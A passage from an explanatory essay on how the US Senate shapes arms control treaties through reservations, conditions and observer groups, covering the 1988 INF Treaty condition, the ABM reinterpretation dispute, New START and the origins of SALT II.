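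The United States has also attached statements under other names to treaties that forbid reservations. Its terms for joining a convention on desertification limited its financial obligations and rejected the convention's methods for settling disputes. It also attached a statement on territorial claims to a protocol of the treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America. If such statements change US obligations under a treaty, they are reservations and the treaty prohibits them.

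### Why conditions are the favoured tool

Conditions are especially useful to a president who is a few votes short because no other government has to agree to them. A promise to report on Russian compliance or maintain a weapons laboratory involves only the president and Congress, so Russia gets no chance to ask for something in return. The president can ratify as soon as any preliminary requirements are met, and a senator who wanted the promise gets it in writing, in the same document that gives the Senate's consent.

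Conditions can also include the other instruments. The 1997 resolution put declarations and certifications inside a list of conditions that "shall be binding upon the President", which avoided an argument about whether a declaration is binding.

However, a condition can't change what the treaty allows the other side to do. A senator who thinks the inspections are too weak can use a condition to get regular reports on cheating, but not better inspections. A condition can also be a killer amendment if it requires the president to certify something untrue before ratifying.

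### What "binding" means

Whether a condition is worth a senator's vote depends partly on what happens if a president breaks it. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law*, an influential summary of the law, says that a president who makes a treaty must include the Senate's reservations and follow its understandings. The legal scholars Stefan Riesenfeld and Frederick Abbott argue that the Senate cannot impose some kinds of condition, because its power to consent to treaties does not let it make domestic law without the House. Buys takes a position in between, treating reservations as binding but allowing presidents some room to disagree with the other conditions.

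American courts have generally applied the Senate's terms, but most of the cases concern individuals, such as people fighting deportation to countries where they fear torture. If a president fails to send Congress a report, it is hard to see who could sue. Courts might also treat the dispute as a political question for the other branches to settle. The Supreme Court declined in 1979 to stop Jimmy Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, and Sims, in *The Asymmetrical Nature of the U.S. Treaty Processes*, concludes that presidents can leave treaties without fear that the courts will intervene. A president who cannot accept the Senate's terms may therefore be able to abandon the treaty.

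The remaining remedies are mostly political. The Senate can refuse money or appointments, and a president with another treaty to pass has reason to keep promises about the last one. Rynearson recalls a chair of the Foreign Relations Committee threatening to stall diplomatic appointments until the president submitted a particular agreement as a treaty. Senators can also write a penalty into a condition, as they did in 1997 by withholding part of the American contribution to the chemical weapons inspectorate until the president made a certification.

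A president can accept the Senate's terms and still keep some freedom. The day after the vote, Clinton (1997) promised in his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* to implement all 28 conditions, but "without prejudice" to his constitutional authority over diplomacy and the implementation of treaties. He added that a condition "cannot alter the allocation of authority and responsibility under the Constitution".

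This was a fairly orthodox statement of law. The Congressional Research Service agrees that the Senate cannot use a condition to exercise a power that belongs exclusively to another branch. But Clinton did not identify any condition that did so, which left him or a later president free to raise the objection when it became convenient. One obvious candidate was a requirement that an American representative attend and vote at every conference on amending the convention, since that is an instruction about how to conduct diplomacy.

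One of the Senate's conditions barred payments under the convention without both a law authorising them and an appropriation. Clinton announced that he would read it as allowing a provision in an appropriations act to serve as both, as Congress had allowed in the past. In effect, he attached his own understanding to the Senate's condition.

### Which treaties attract reservations

David Auerswald and Forrest Maltzman examined 796 treaties from 1947 to 2000 in *Policymaking through Advice and Consent* (2003). The Senate attached reservations to 20% of them, according to Buys, who summarises the study. Auerswald and Maltzman separated "high politics", meaning security and sovereignty, from "low politics", which included trade, extradition and human rights. They expected senators to pay more attention to high politics, and reservations were more common there. Reservations were also more common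 on treaties between two countries and after the Cold War consensus broke down.

Reservations were no more likely when the committee chair came from the party opposed to the president. Kelley and Pevehouse found, however, that treaties waited longer under conservative chairs. A hostile chair may have more influence over whether the Senate considers a treaty than over the terms on which it consents.

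These results suggest that an arms treaty is more likely than a tax treaty to attract a reservation. They are less useful for understanding the bargaining over arms treaties, because the study, as Buys describes it, left out understandings and declarations, and a president could make dozens of promises to the Senate without the treaty carrying a reservation.

Buys counted all three kinds of attachment, but only on treaties with many parties. The United States attached at least one to 18 of the 145 such treaties it joined in the 1960s and 1970s (12%), and to 21 of the 62 it joined in the 2000s (34%). Five of the eight treaties on non-nuclear weapons had at least one, among the highest rates for any subject, compared with 14% of trade treaties. Buys also found reservations more common in high politics, by 23% to 13%. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the overall count, in which only 36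 of 380 treaties, about 9%, had reservations, so the direction of the difference is more believable than its size.

### Saving treaties or emptying them

Defenders of the practice argue that the United States would otherwise join fewer treaties. Buys suggests that attachments let countries fit a treaty to their own laws, and considers this acceptable as long as they are open about it and respect the treaty's basic purpose. The Genocide Convention is a plausible example of a treaty that needed reservations to pass. It waited in the Senate from 1949 until 1986, when senators approved it with reservations by 83 to 11, but nobody can be sure that the reservations secured its approval.

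Critics reply that the United States sometimes joins a treaty without accepting much of it. Sims describes the human rights treaties it has ratified as "hobbled" by their attachments. *How American Treaty Behavior Threatens National Security* (2008) lists these attachments among the American practices that have caused concern abroad. The criticism is strongest for human rights treaties, where a government can limit its own duties without losing much in return. It is weaker for a treaty with Russia, which can refuse a reservation and loses nothing from a condition that only requires reports to Congress.

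There is some evidence that other countries copy the practice. Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, campaigned for a clause stating that a treaty could not require anything the Constitution prohibited. The Senate attached it to the Genocide Convention as a reservation. Eight senators on the committee had warned that this would invite similar reservations from countries "that can easily change their constitutions". In 1989 the Senate added a milder version to six treaties on sharing evidence in criminal cases, this time calling it an understanding so that the other countries would not have to expressly accept it.

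The committee's majority, which opposed the clause, later reported that twelve Western European governments had objected to the genocide reservation. Four of the six countries in the evidence treaties had expressed strong concerns, adopted matching provisos of their own, or both. When the Senate approved the Convention Against Torture in 1990, it turned the clause into a proviso that the president would send to other parties separately from the instrument of ratification. Claiborne Pell, the committee's chair, explained that other countries could not use the proviso to limit their own obligations because it was not a reservation. By 1992 the committee was treating the clause as a purely domestic matter, and from 1997 to 2000 the Senate attached it to nearly all of the 104 treaties it approved.

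## The INF Treaty in 1988: holding presidents to what the Senate was told

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, agreeing to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It was unusually popular for an arms treaty. The House of Representatives, which has no say over treaties, endorsed it by 393 to 7, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). But the Senate attached a condition that Reagan strongly disliked, and has restated it many times since. Senators wanted to stop presidents from changing what a treaty means after the Senate has approved it, because Reagan's administration had just tried to do that to an older treaty.

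### The new reading of the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 kept the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against each other's missiles. The idea was that neither would strike first if it could not block the retaliation. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. In March 1983 Reagan announced a plan for space-based defences, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars". *On the Record*, Love's 2013 article on treaty negotiating documents, recounts that the administration at first promised its research would comply with the treaty.

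In October 1985 the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty did not ban developing and testing defences that used new technologies. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had reached this reading largely from the negotiating record, a loose collection of classified documents from the talks. He argued that the Soviets had refused to limit technologies that did not yet exist and had agreed only not to deploy them without further discussions. If he was right, Article V covered only the technology of 1972, and the United States could test a laser in space as long as it did not deploy one.

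Senators could not check this, because the record was secret and nobody had shown it to them in 1972. The administration resisted releasing it but eventually gave in. Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, published a detailed study in the spring of 1987. He concluded that the American negotiators had obtained Soviet agreement to the traditional reading, and that officials had described the treaty to the Senate that way.

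*The Treaty Power* (1989), by Joseph Biden and John Ritch, is the fullest account of the dispute. Biden, then a Democratic senator from Delaware, led the opposition to Sofaer, and Ritch worked for the Foreign Relations Committee, so neither was neutral. But some of their evidence does not depend on their judgement. Sofaer withdrew a claim that the 1972 hearings supported the new reading, blaming "young lawyers" on his staff. Richard Nixon, who had signed the ABM Treaty, said in 1988 that there was "no question" his administration had presented the narrow interpretation to the Senate.

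Nunn and Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, also added an amendment to the annual defence bill that blocked any test forbidden by the traditional, narrow reading of the ABM Treaty. Reagan threatened to veto the bill over the amendment (Los Angeles Times, 1987), but the restriction became law. The administration also said it would follow the narrow reading in practice, while maintaining that the broad one was legally sound. By the time the INF Treaty reached the Senate in January 1988, Congress had blocked the tests but had not settled that legal dispute.

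### Are presidents bound by their officials' explanations?

As the factual case weakened, Sofaer relied more on the claim that a president could disregard much of what officials had told the Senate about a treaty. Sofaer testified that the Senate consents to the treaty itself, "irrespective of the explanations". In March 1988 the White House stated this position more carefully, saying it would consider an interpretation binding only if the Senate had "generally understood", "clearly intended" and "relied upon" it.

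These requirements are very hard to meet, though they sound reasonable. Suppose officials testify that a treaty bans a certain kind of test, every senator accepts this, and nobody mentions it again. A later president could point out that there is no evidence that the Senate intended or relied on that reading. Biden and Ritch observe that the least controversial parts of a treaty would therefore be the easiest to reinterpret. The Senate could protect itself only by writing every important explanation into its resolution, which the Foreign Relations Committee warned could take months.

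The administration's best reply was that if an official mistakenly gave the Senate too strict an account of a treaty, the United States would have to obey the strict version while the Soviet Union followed the looser one. This could happen, but Sofaer never produced a real example, and the ABM Treaty was not one, since the Soviets accepted the strict reading too. If it did happen, the president could try to renegotiate the treaty or withdraw from it.

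### The condition

Biden drafted a condition for the INF resolution but soon went into hospital, leaving others to see it through. Robert Byrd, the majority leader, made a small change to protect it from hostile amendments. The final version had four parts:

- The United States must interpret the treaty according to the "common understanding" that the president and the Senate shared when the Senate gave its consent.
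- That understanding rests first on the text of the treaty and the resolution, and second on what the president and authorised officials told the Senate about the text's meaning and legal effect.
- The president cannot adopt a different interpretation unless the Senate consents to a new treaty or protocol, or Congress passes a law.
- If there was no common understanding on some point, US law settles it.

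The committee reasoned that the Senate cannot consent to something it does not understand, and that it learns what a treaty means mainly from the officials who present it. In the committee's view, senators who hear an explanation and do not challenge it have accepted it. Courts reason similarly when they use what officials told Congress to interpret a statute.

The condition also cited the treaty clauses of the Constitution as its basis. Supporters considered this essential because the condition applied only to the INF Treaty. Without the citation, a president could have argued that officials' explanations were binding only when the Senate attached such a condition, which it had not done in 1972. During negotiations over a compromise, the administration and its allies kept trying to remove any mention of the Constitution.

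William Cohen, a Maine Republican who opposed the new reading of the ABM Treaty, added the fourth part of the condition late. It changed little, but it gave Republicans who privately agreed with the condition a way to vote for it without openly defying Reagan. The committee had adopted the condition by 12 to 7. With Cohen's addition, the full Senate approved it by 72 to 27 on 26 May. Bob Dole, the Republican leader, was among those who changed sides. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, then tried to write the administration's three tests into the condition and lost by 30 to 67.

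Byrd was willing to risk a close vote on the condition because he calculated that the treaty would pass with or without it. Reagan was about to meet Gorbachev in Moscow, where they planned to exchange ratification documents, so the administration had little time to hold out. The treaty's popularity made a condition more likely, because senators could add something the president disliked with little risk of losing the treaty.

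Reagan ratified the treaty on these terms and objected afterwards. In a message of 10 June, published by the Reagan Library (1988), he complained that the condition ranked officials' statements above the parties' intentions and later conduct. He also wrote that a condition could not "alter the allocation of rights and duties under the Constitution", and Clinton used very similar words in 1997. But Reagan denied that his administration claimed a right to disregard authoritative statements to the Senate, a position that differed sharply from Sofaer's testimony. He promised not to change the interpretation of the INF Treaty and expected the disagreement to have no practical effect. Nunn called the message "entertaining but irrelevant".

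### A question that only Moscow could settle

The dispute over whether the 1972 ABM Treaty covered later inventions raised the same question about the INF Treaty, which might not cover a missile that carried some future weapon in place of a warhead. A Senate condition could settle how the United States interpreted the treaty, but it could not bind the Soviet Union.

The secretary of state, George Shultz, discussed the problem with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in April 1988. Their governments exchanged notes in Geneva on 12 May. The American note stated that the treaty banned all missiles in the relevant range that either side had tested or deployed to carry weapons using "current or future technologies". The Soviet reply repeated the American text in full and agreed to it. At the end of May the two governments gave the notes the same force as the treaty. NTI, a nonprofit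 that works on nuclear dangers, reproduces the notes with the treaty.

The Harvard Crimson's *Schultz, Soviet Agree on Verification* reported that the notes were meant to persuade Nunn and other critics. At the same meeting, the two sides resolved several disputes about inspections that had led the Senate to postpone its debate. The Soviets agreed to let American inspectors look inside missile canisters but not remove the contents. The Americans refused to let the Soviets inspect their stored Pershing 1A missiles but told them how many there were and where they were stored.

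According to a member of the American delegation writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2012), Nunn also complained that loose wording would let the Soviets keep making a key part of their SS-20 missile. The negotiators returned to Geneva for a long session with "puzzled but intensely irritated" Soviet counterparts, fixed the wording and won Nunn's vote.

The administration met these demands by going back to Moscow rather than by promising new weapons at home. This supports the Schelling conjecture, the idea that a difficult Senate can help American negotiators get better terms, but only fairly weakly, since the Soviets' puzzlement suggests they had never planned to use the supposed loophole. The agreement on future weapons also had a drawback for the United States, because it restricted American missiles too.

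### The amendments and the vote

Conservative Republicans led by Jesse Helms of North Carolina spent much of May trying to change or delay the treaty. The table lists their main attempts. The Senate rejected most of them by voting to table them, which defeats a proposal without a vote on its merits. For those votes, the first number is how many senators opposed tabling.

| Proposal | Senator | For–against | Source and date |
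|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the treaty invalid because no Soviet government official signed it | Helms | 6–91 | Voteview, 18 May |
| Wait until the president certifies Soviet compliance with the ABM Treaty | Symms | 11–85 | Voteview, 20 May |
| Wait until the president certifies Soviet compliance with SALT II | Symms | 8–89 | Voteview, 20 May |
| Wait until the president certifies that NATO has supplies for 15 days of conventional defence | Humphrey | 8–73 | Voteview, 20 May |
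| Wait until the president certifies that Soviet reports on the SS-20 are accurate | Helms | 13–81 | Voteview, 23 May |
| Wait until both countries ratify a treaty cutting long-range weapons | Humphrey | 5–81 | Voteview, 23 May |
| Ban missile stages that resemble or could replace those of another banned missile | Wallop | 26–68 | Voteview, 23 May |
| Allow withdrawal if either side gives false information | Helms | 9–89 | Voteview, 25 May |

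Several of these were killer amendments. Reagan could hardly have certified that the Soviets were complying with SALT II when his conservative supporters had argued the previous autumn that they were violating it. The proposal with the most support, from Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming, was closer to Nunn's worry about the SS-20 and dealt with a possible weakness in the treaty itself. Even its 26 supporters would have been too few to block consent.

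Delay was a more realistic threat. Nunn put the chance of approval before the Moscow summit at only 60%, according to a 24 May newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. Byrd and Dole then moved to limit debate, and Helms conceded that "the ballgame was over", the Los Angeles Times reported in *‘I’m Licked,’ Helms Says as He Negotiates INF Pact*. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 to 5 on 27 May. Supporters had expected about ten votes against it, but Helms was joined only by Wallop, Steve Symms of Idaho, Gordon Humphrey of New Hampshire and one Democrat, Ernest Hollings of South Carolina.

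### How much was Reagan's reputation worth?

Reagan did not have to offer weapons spending in return for an endorsement, which is what the theory of the ratification premium would predict for a hawk. Goldfien considers Reagan's hawkish reputation crucial to winning support at home, but gives Gorbachev's dovishness at least as much credit for ending the Cold War. Reagan's reputation also made him a more attractive partner for Gorbachev, who valued his ability to deliver American support. Reagan, in turn, found a dovish counterpart easier to deal with.

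This argument is about public support for ending a rivalry, not about what senators demand in return for approving a treaty. It also assumes that leaders know more than the people who judge them. Goldfien doubts that a hawkish reputation helps an autocrat much with well-informed officials, and the same reasoning would seem to apply to a senator like Nunn. Senators could judge for themselves whether the treaty was safe, without relying on Reagan's signature, because the administration gave the Senate all 31 volumes of the INF negotiating record, answered more than 1,300 written questions and sent witnesses to over 70 hearings.

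The treaty's terms may also explain the easy vote. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, call it "hugely unequal" for the Soviets. Reagan's own officials had once thought the American proposal to eliminate the missiles was non-negotiable, but Gorbachev accepted it. According to NTI's *INF Treaty*, the Soviets also gave up the SS-23 at American insistence, although they maintained they had never tested it to a range of 500 kilometres. Any president could have made a strong case for such a deal. Reagan's reputation probably reduced the number of conservatives who voted no, but a dovish president might well have won with the same treaty too.

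Reagan's reputation as a hawk also did not prevent the condition, and may have made it more likely. A hawk's signature reassures senators who fear that a treaty gives too much away, but not those who fear that the president will later look for a way out of it, as the ABM dispute had given them good reason to. A hawkish president may therefore have to promise dovish senators that a treaty will last, even if he can avoid the side payments a dove may need to persuade hawkish senators that it is safe.

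### Later treaties and the negotiating record

The Senate has usually repeated the condition in a sentence affirming that its principles apply to all treaties. In 1997 it did so for both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the change to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. During debate on the latter, a senator said in the Congressional Record that many of the attached conditions "seek to bind the executive branch to its asserted purpose". The Senate reaffirmed the principle in 2010 as a declaration in its New START resolution. Biden and Ritch had hoped that citing the Constitution would make such repetition unnecessary, though repeating a sentence takes senators almost no effort.

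Access to negotiating records did not become routine. By September 1987 Claiborne Pell, chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, had requested the records of twenty treaties, including a tax treaty with Denmark, because he no longer trusted the administration. But once the committee had the INF record, it decided not to make a formal finding about its contents. It argued that negotiators would be less candid if they expected senators to read everything, and that the documents were not an agreed account of the talks. The condition also made the record less important, since a president could no longer use it to override what officials had told the Senate.

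The issue returned in May 2010, when six Republicans on the committee asked Barack Obama for the New START negotiating record. They suspected a secret promise to limit American missile defences, partly because Russia had declared that the treaty would work only if the United States did not expand them. Obama refused, and the Senate approved the treaty anyway. As a compromise, Love proposes that the committee receive the relevant documents in confidence, but only after deciding that part of a treaty is ambiguous. That would help with unclear wording, such as the language Nunn questioned in 1988, but would be less useful against a secret promise, which a president could make without making the text ambiguous.

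## Senators at the negotiations: the Arms Control Observer Group

In 1985 the Senate created the Arms Control Observer Group so that some of its members could follow talks with the Soviet Union while the treaty text could still be changed. If a senator finds a problem in the negotiating record after a treaty is signed, fixing it means renegotiating with the other side.

Giving senators early access to the negotiations can help a president. Negotiators can explain why they gave up one thing to get another, which is hard to tell from the finished treaty. If a senator objects, they can try to change the text before the treaty is signed. A senator who has spent two years giving advice may also come to see the treaty as partly his or her own work. And the observers learn enough to reassure senators who know less. But in the model of Kreps and colleagues, this influence over other senators also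 lets an endorser demand concessions, so a president who briefs senators gives them more bargaining power with the White House.

### Earlier attempts

Woodrow Wilson distrusted the idea of including senators in negotiations. In 1907, while president of Princeton University, he wrote that independent advisers could become "not his advisers, but his masters", in a passage quoted by the Wilson Center. He also thought that once a president had completed a negotiation, the Senate "may feel itself committed also". But after he took no senators to the Paris peace conference in 1919, the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles that November and again in March 1920.

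Wilson could probably have won some of the votes he lacked. According to American Foreign Relations' *Congressional Power*, only a few Republicans opposed joining the League of Nations under any circumstances, and some wanted only minor changes. Most followed Henry Cabot Lodge, whose "strong" reservations amounted to opposing the League as Wilson had designed it. Taking one or two of the milder Republicans to Paris might have helped. But Wilson also refused to accept Lodge's reservations afterwards, so leaving senators at home was not the only reason he lost.

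In 1945 the American delegation that helped write the United Nations Charter included Tom Connally, the Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and Arthur Vandenberg, an influential Michigan Republican. The Senate approved the charter by 89 to 2. The charter was popular enough that it would probably have passed without their involvement.

Jimmy Carter's administration let members of Congress attend the SALT II talks as advisers, but this did not save the treaty. Brumage recounts in *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty* that Robert Byrd, then majority leader, also led a delegation to see the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in the summer of 1979, after the two governments had already signed the treaty.

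Senators' access to arms talks has depended more on the president's cooperation than their access to trade talks has. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2001 that the law requires the president to choose some members of Congress as accredited advisers to American trade delegations.

### The group of 1985

Byrd and Bob Dole, the Republican majority leader, proposed the Observer Group in a resolution that the Senate approved unanimously on 3 January 1985. The next day the two men named five senators from each party, according to a press release from Dole's office, *Dole, Byrd Select Senate Observers for Arms Talks with Soviets* (1985). Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican, was chairman and Sam Nunn was co-chairman. The members ranged from the liberal Edward Kennedy to Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming conservative. Dole and Byrd were also members because of their leadership positions, bringing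 the total to twelve.

The fullest history of the group is the Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group*. The founders were thinking of three treaties from the 1970s that presidents had signed but the Senate had not approved. They complained that the Foreign Relations Committee became expert on a treaty while the rest of the Senate paid attention "only sporadically" and usually "after the fact". Nunn said he wanted the Senate to fulfil the "advice half" of its constitutional role as well as the consent half. Reagan endorsed the plan, and his secretary of state, George Shultz, expected it to help unify the two parties.

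The observers' duties were to advise the American negotiators and report to the Senate. They first went to Geneva in March 1985 for the opening of the talks. Six or more senators usually visited during each round, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senators Expect Summit in '86, Possibly in California* (1986). House members made similar trips. In Washington, the group held closed briefings for senators and their staff, and some staff could read classified papers. Its work later extended to talks on conventional forces and chemical weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Thoughts on Strengthening Senate Oversight of Nuclear Arms Control* (2013).

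Senate observers could question the American team in confidence and meet Soviet delegates informally, but they did not take part in the talks, according to Annenberg Classroom. If senators had been free to offer terms, the Soviets could have looked for a better deal from them than from the president's negotiators.

### What the observers changed

In their 1985 report, the observers promised that the Senate would be "as patient as necessary to achieve a sound agreement". This may have strengthened the negotiators' position, since the Soviets had less reason to hope that the Senate would push Reagan into a hurried deal. Senators also got an early idea of which treaty was likely to come first. In May 1986, Stevens and two Democrats, Al Gore and Jay Rockefeller, returned from Geneva and reported "very slow" progress on medium-range missiles and none on long-range weapons or defences in space.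 The INF Treaty came more than a year and a half later.

Clauses that the observers improved before signature are harder to find. A member of the INF delegation recalled in The Foreign Service Journal that the negotiators worked with a core group of senators throughout to make ratification easier. But the process "didn't lend itself to casual congressional engagement", and interest in Congress rose only near the end. Much of the Observer Group's purpose was to catch problems before signature, but Nunn, who had been one of its leaders for about three years, objected to the wording on the SS-20 only after the signing.

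The Federation of American Scientists states that every original member voted for the INF Treaty, but one of them, Wallop, voted against it. The Federation makes the same claim about the 1992 vote on the first START treaty, so that claim may also be wrong.

RAND's *Congress Can Save Arms Control* (2018) concludes that consultation "likely eased" approval of the INF Treaty. That is plausible, but the INF Treaty and START I each got 93 votes, far more than they needed, at a time when both parties supported arms control. The Federation acknowledges that this makes the Observer Group's influence hard to show.

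The expertise that members gained may have mattered more than their votes. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) describes the group as an informal think tank inside the Senate, whose members later helped write laws on the nuclear dangers left by the Soviet collapse. The best-known law came from Nunn and Richard Lugar, another original member. Their 1991 programme paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, and it helped carry out START after the Soviet breakup left weapons covered by the treaty in four countries.

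### The Working Group and New START

In 1999 Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, had the group renamed the National Security Working Group and expanded the talks it could observe to include missile defence and export controls. The Federation of American Scientists sees this as an attempt to weaken the Senate's attention to arms control. The group then did little under George W. Bush, who negotiated few binding agreements for it to follow.

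The Arms Control Observer Group began meeting again in 2009, when the Obama administration started briefing senators on the New START talks. That November, Jon Kyl, a co-chair of the group and the leading Republican voice on nuclear weapons, went to Geneva with Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat. They filed a classified memorandum for the other members, and were the only senators who travelled to observe the talks.

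In *NSWG Travel*, a Senate speech, Kyl (2009) said that administrations should listen to senators' advice "if they expect to earn the Senate's consent". The first START treaty was due to expire in two weeks, and he had found almost no discussion in Geneva of how to keep its inspections going until a new treaty took effect. He said this "borders on malpractice". He thought the administration had settled the size of the cuts first and left verification too late, and he would have preferred to extend the old treaty for five years. He also warned against rushing to finish before Obama collected the Nobel Peace Prize in December.

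The group existed to hear objections like these, and Kyl raised them while negotiators could still change the text. The talks continued past the Nobel ceremony and ended with the treaty's signing in April 2010. Kyl said he hoped to be able to support the treaty, but he eventually voted against it.

His behaviour in the group's meetings gave some warning of this. According to one account quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, he looked for weaknesses to attack in front of his colleagues, and for him "there wasn't a getting to yes option". Senate staff responded by opening the meetings to everyone on the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees and making sure a senior Democrat, John Kerry or Carl Levin, was there to answer him. About half of those invited attended.

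Levin later defended the group in a debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Authorizing Expenditures by Committees* (2013). He said that members had asked many questions and given advice from the beginning of the talks, and that this had let the administration deal with concerns before the Senate took up the treaty. But only four of the thirteen Republicans who voted for New START belonged to the Working Group: Bob Corker, George Voinovich, Thad Cochran and Lugar, who strongly supported the treaty anyway.

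### Asking twice

A senator who wins a concession during the talks can ask for another before the vote, because nothing the senator tells the negotiators is a promise to support the treaty. The negotiators may also have had to give the other side something in return for the first concession.

Kyl's requests continued after the talks had ended. In February 2010, before the signing, he, John McCain and Joe Lieberman wrote to Obama's national security adviser about Russian attempts to limit American missile defences, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Kyl Tries to Make Something out of Nothing on New START* (2010). He then bargained for months over money for nuclear weapons. In November Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association complained that Kyl wanted even more money for the weapons laboratories, on top of an $80 billion plan. In December Kyl gave the Senate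 fourteen points against ratification. Collina and Kimball replied in *New START Floor Debate* that none was new and that the administration and the Foreign Relations Committee had already addressed them all.

Kimball and Collina were campaigning for the treaty, and a senator can hear an answer and remain unconvinced. A late request can also be reasonable, as Nunn's was, if it concerns the treaty's wording.

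A president can reduce the problem by making a concession take effect only after the vote, although the senator may then doubt that it will ever come. The president can also brief more senators, because informed moderates should endorse a safe treaty without asking for anything, and the more of them there are, the less the president needs any particular senator. The Arms Control Association's *Obama Pushes for Vote on New START* (2010) describes how the White House quickly turned to moderate Republicans when Kyl came out against holding the vote in 2010. Staff had tried to contain Kyl by opening the Working Group's meetings to two whole committees, which probably made this easier.

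The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that negotiating with Kyl still had some value, because it showed other Republicans that the treaty's supporters were serious about maintaining the nuclear stockpile.

### Observers as advocates

The opposite worry is that senators who have helped with a treaty will defend a weak text. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says, with approval, that the organisers of the original group deliberately made members feel like part of the process. A critic could say that a senator who has enjoyed secret briefings and trips to Geneva is no longer an impartial judge of the resulting treaty.

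There isn't much evidence that being observers made senators more likely to support treaties. Wallop opposed the INF Treaty, Nunn forced a correction to it and Kyl became the leading critic of New START. Lugar and Kennedy supported arms control anyway, so their votes are little evidence of the effect of being observers.

However, secrecy makes it hard to be sure. In March 2013 Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, proposed ending the Working Group's $700,000 annual funding. He said there were no public records of its meetings in the previous three years, or of its staff and their salaries, and that the Foreign Relations Committee already did the same job. The Senate rejected his amendment 44 to 53.

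### The Working Group in 2026

The group still exists under the charter the U.S. Senate (2013) adopted. It has twenty members, ten from each party, regardless of which has the majority. It must meet regularly and keep records, and the two party leaders must approve its foreign travel. Members can be official observers at talks on weapons, missile defences or export controls, so talks on AI would qualify only if they concerned one of these subjects.

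The charter was written to expire at the end of 2016, but Senate leaders still make appointments under it. The Congressional Record's *Appointments* (2025) lists nine Democrats, with Jack Reed of Rhode Island as their administrative co-chair. James Risch, an Idaho Republican, had joined the month before, according to the Record's index entry *Risch, James E. (a Senator from Idaho)*. Risch and Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, one of the nine Democrats, voted for Paul's amendment in 2013.

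Members differ on what the group is for. Senator Adam Schiff's office promised work on nuclear proliferation in its announcement, *Sen. Schiff Appointed to U.S. Senate's National Security Working Group* (2025). In *Padilla Appointed to Senate National Security Working Group*, Senator Alex Padilla's office emphasised emerging technologies and human rights and did not mention arms control.

The group has had little to observe. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated the same day, suggests that senators could use the Working Group to get briefings and send observers to relevant negotiations. All the hearings it lists on the subject since late 2025 took place in ordinary committees.

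Supporters of arms control have proposed returning to the original model. The Carnegie Endowment recommended reviving the Observer Group in June 2010, when New START was already before the Senate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also called for its revival in 2013, arguing that such a group works best when no vote is near and there is time to build support slowly. It advised party leaders to choose senators who are serious about the process, and cited Kyl as a cautionary example. Kreps and colleagues note, however, that the senators whose endorsements matter most tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues. If leaders took the Center's advice too far and chose members for their friendliness to arms control, the group would be easier to work with but less able to bring in doubtful votes.

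## The Jackson amendment and the failure of SALT II

In 1972 only two senators voted against the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Senate never voted on the treaty that followed, SALT II. The two outcomes are connected because Richard Nixon won over hawks partly by promising new weapons and an equal treaty next time, and Jimmy Carter was president when senators judged whether the government had kept those promises.

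### Unequal missile numbers

SALT I consisted of the ABM Treaty on missile defences and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes the Interim Agreement as a holding action, meant to give negotiators time to work out something fuller. It froze the two sides at different levels. The United States had 1,054 land-based missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,618. Each could add submarine missiles by scrapping older ones, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. (The Pentagon's official history, the OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, gives the American ceiling as 744. But the United States had 656 submarine missiles and 54 old Titans it could trade in, which makes 710.)

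The administration defended the gap by noting that the agreement did not limit missile accuracy, the number of warheads or long-range bombers, and that the United States led in all three. Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State who was a domestic liberal and a foreign-policy hawk, replied that "you cannot freeze technology", so the Soviets could catch up in warheads and accuracy while keeping their extra launchers. He also complained, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian, that the agreements locked in a four-to-one Soviet advantage in missile payload.

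Supporters compared the agreement with what the Soviets would have built without one. Critical testimony reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) objects that this comparison ignores how far the balance had moved since the talks began. Nixon made the same comparison as the supporters in private, saying that the United States had "no cards to play with" on offensive weapons because it was building no new land-based missiles and Congress would not pay for a crash programme. He added that nobody could talk that way in testimony.

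### What Nixon promised

The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff made a late demand for new weapons, and the administration agreed to fund the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Some evidence from the time supports Henry Kissinger's later remark that it was going to do this anyway. During the talks, Nixon asked whether a deal would endanger the new submarine and said "I don't want to give away that submarine thing", according to the Office of the Historian's *Conversation Among President Nixon, the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. He had also requested extra money for Trident before the agreements were complete.

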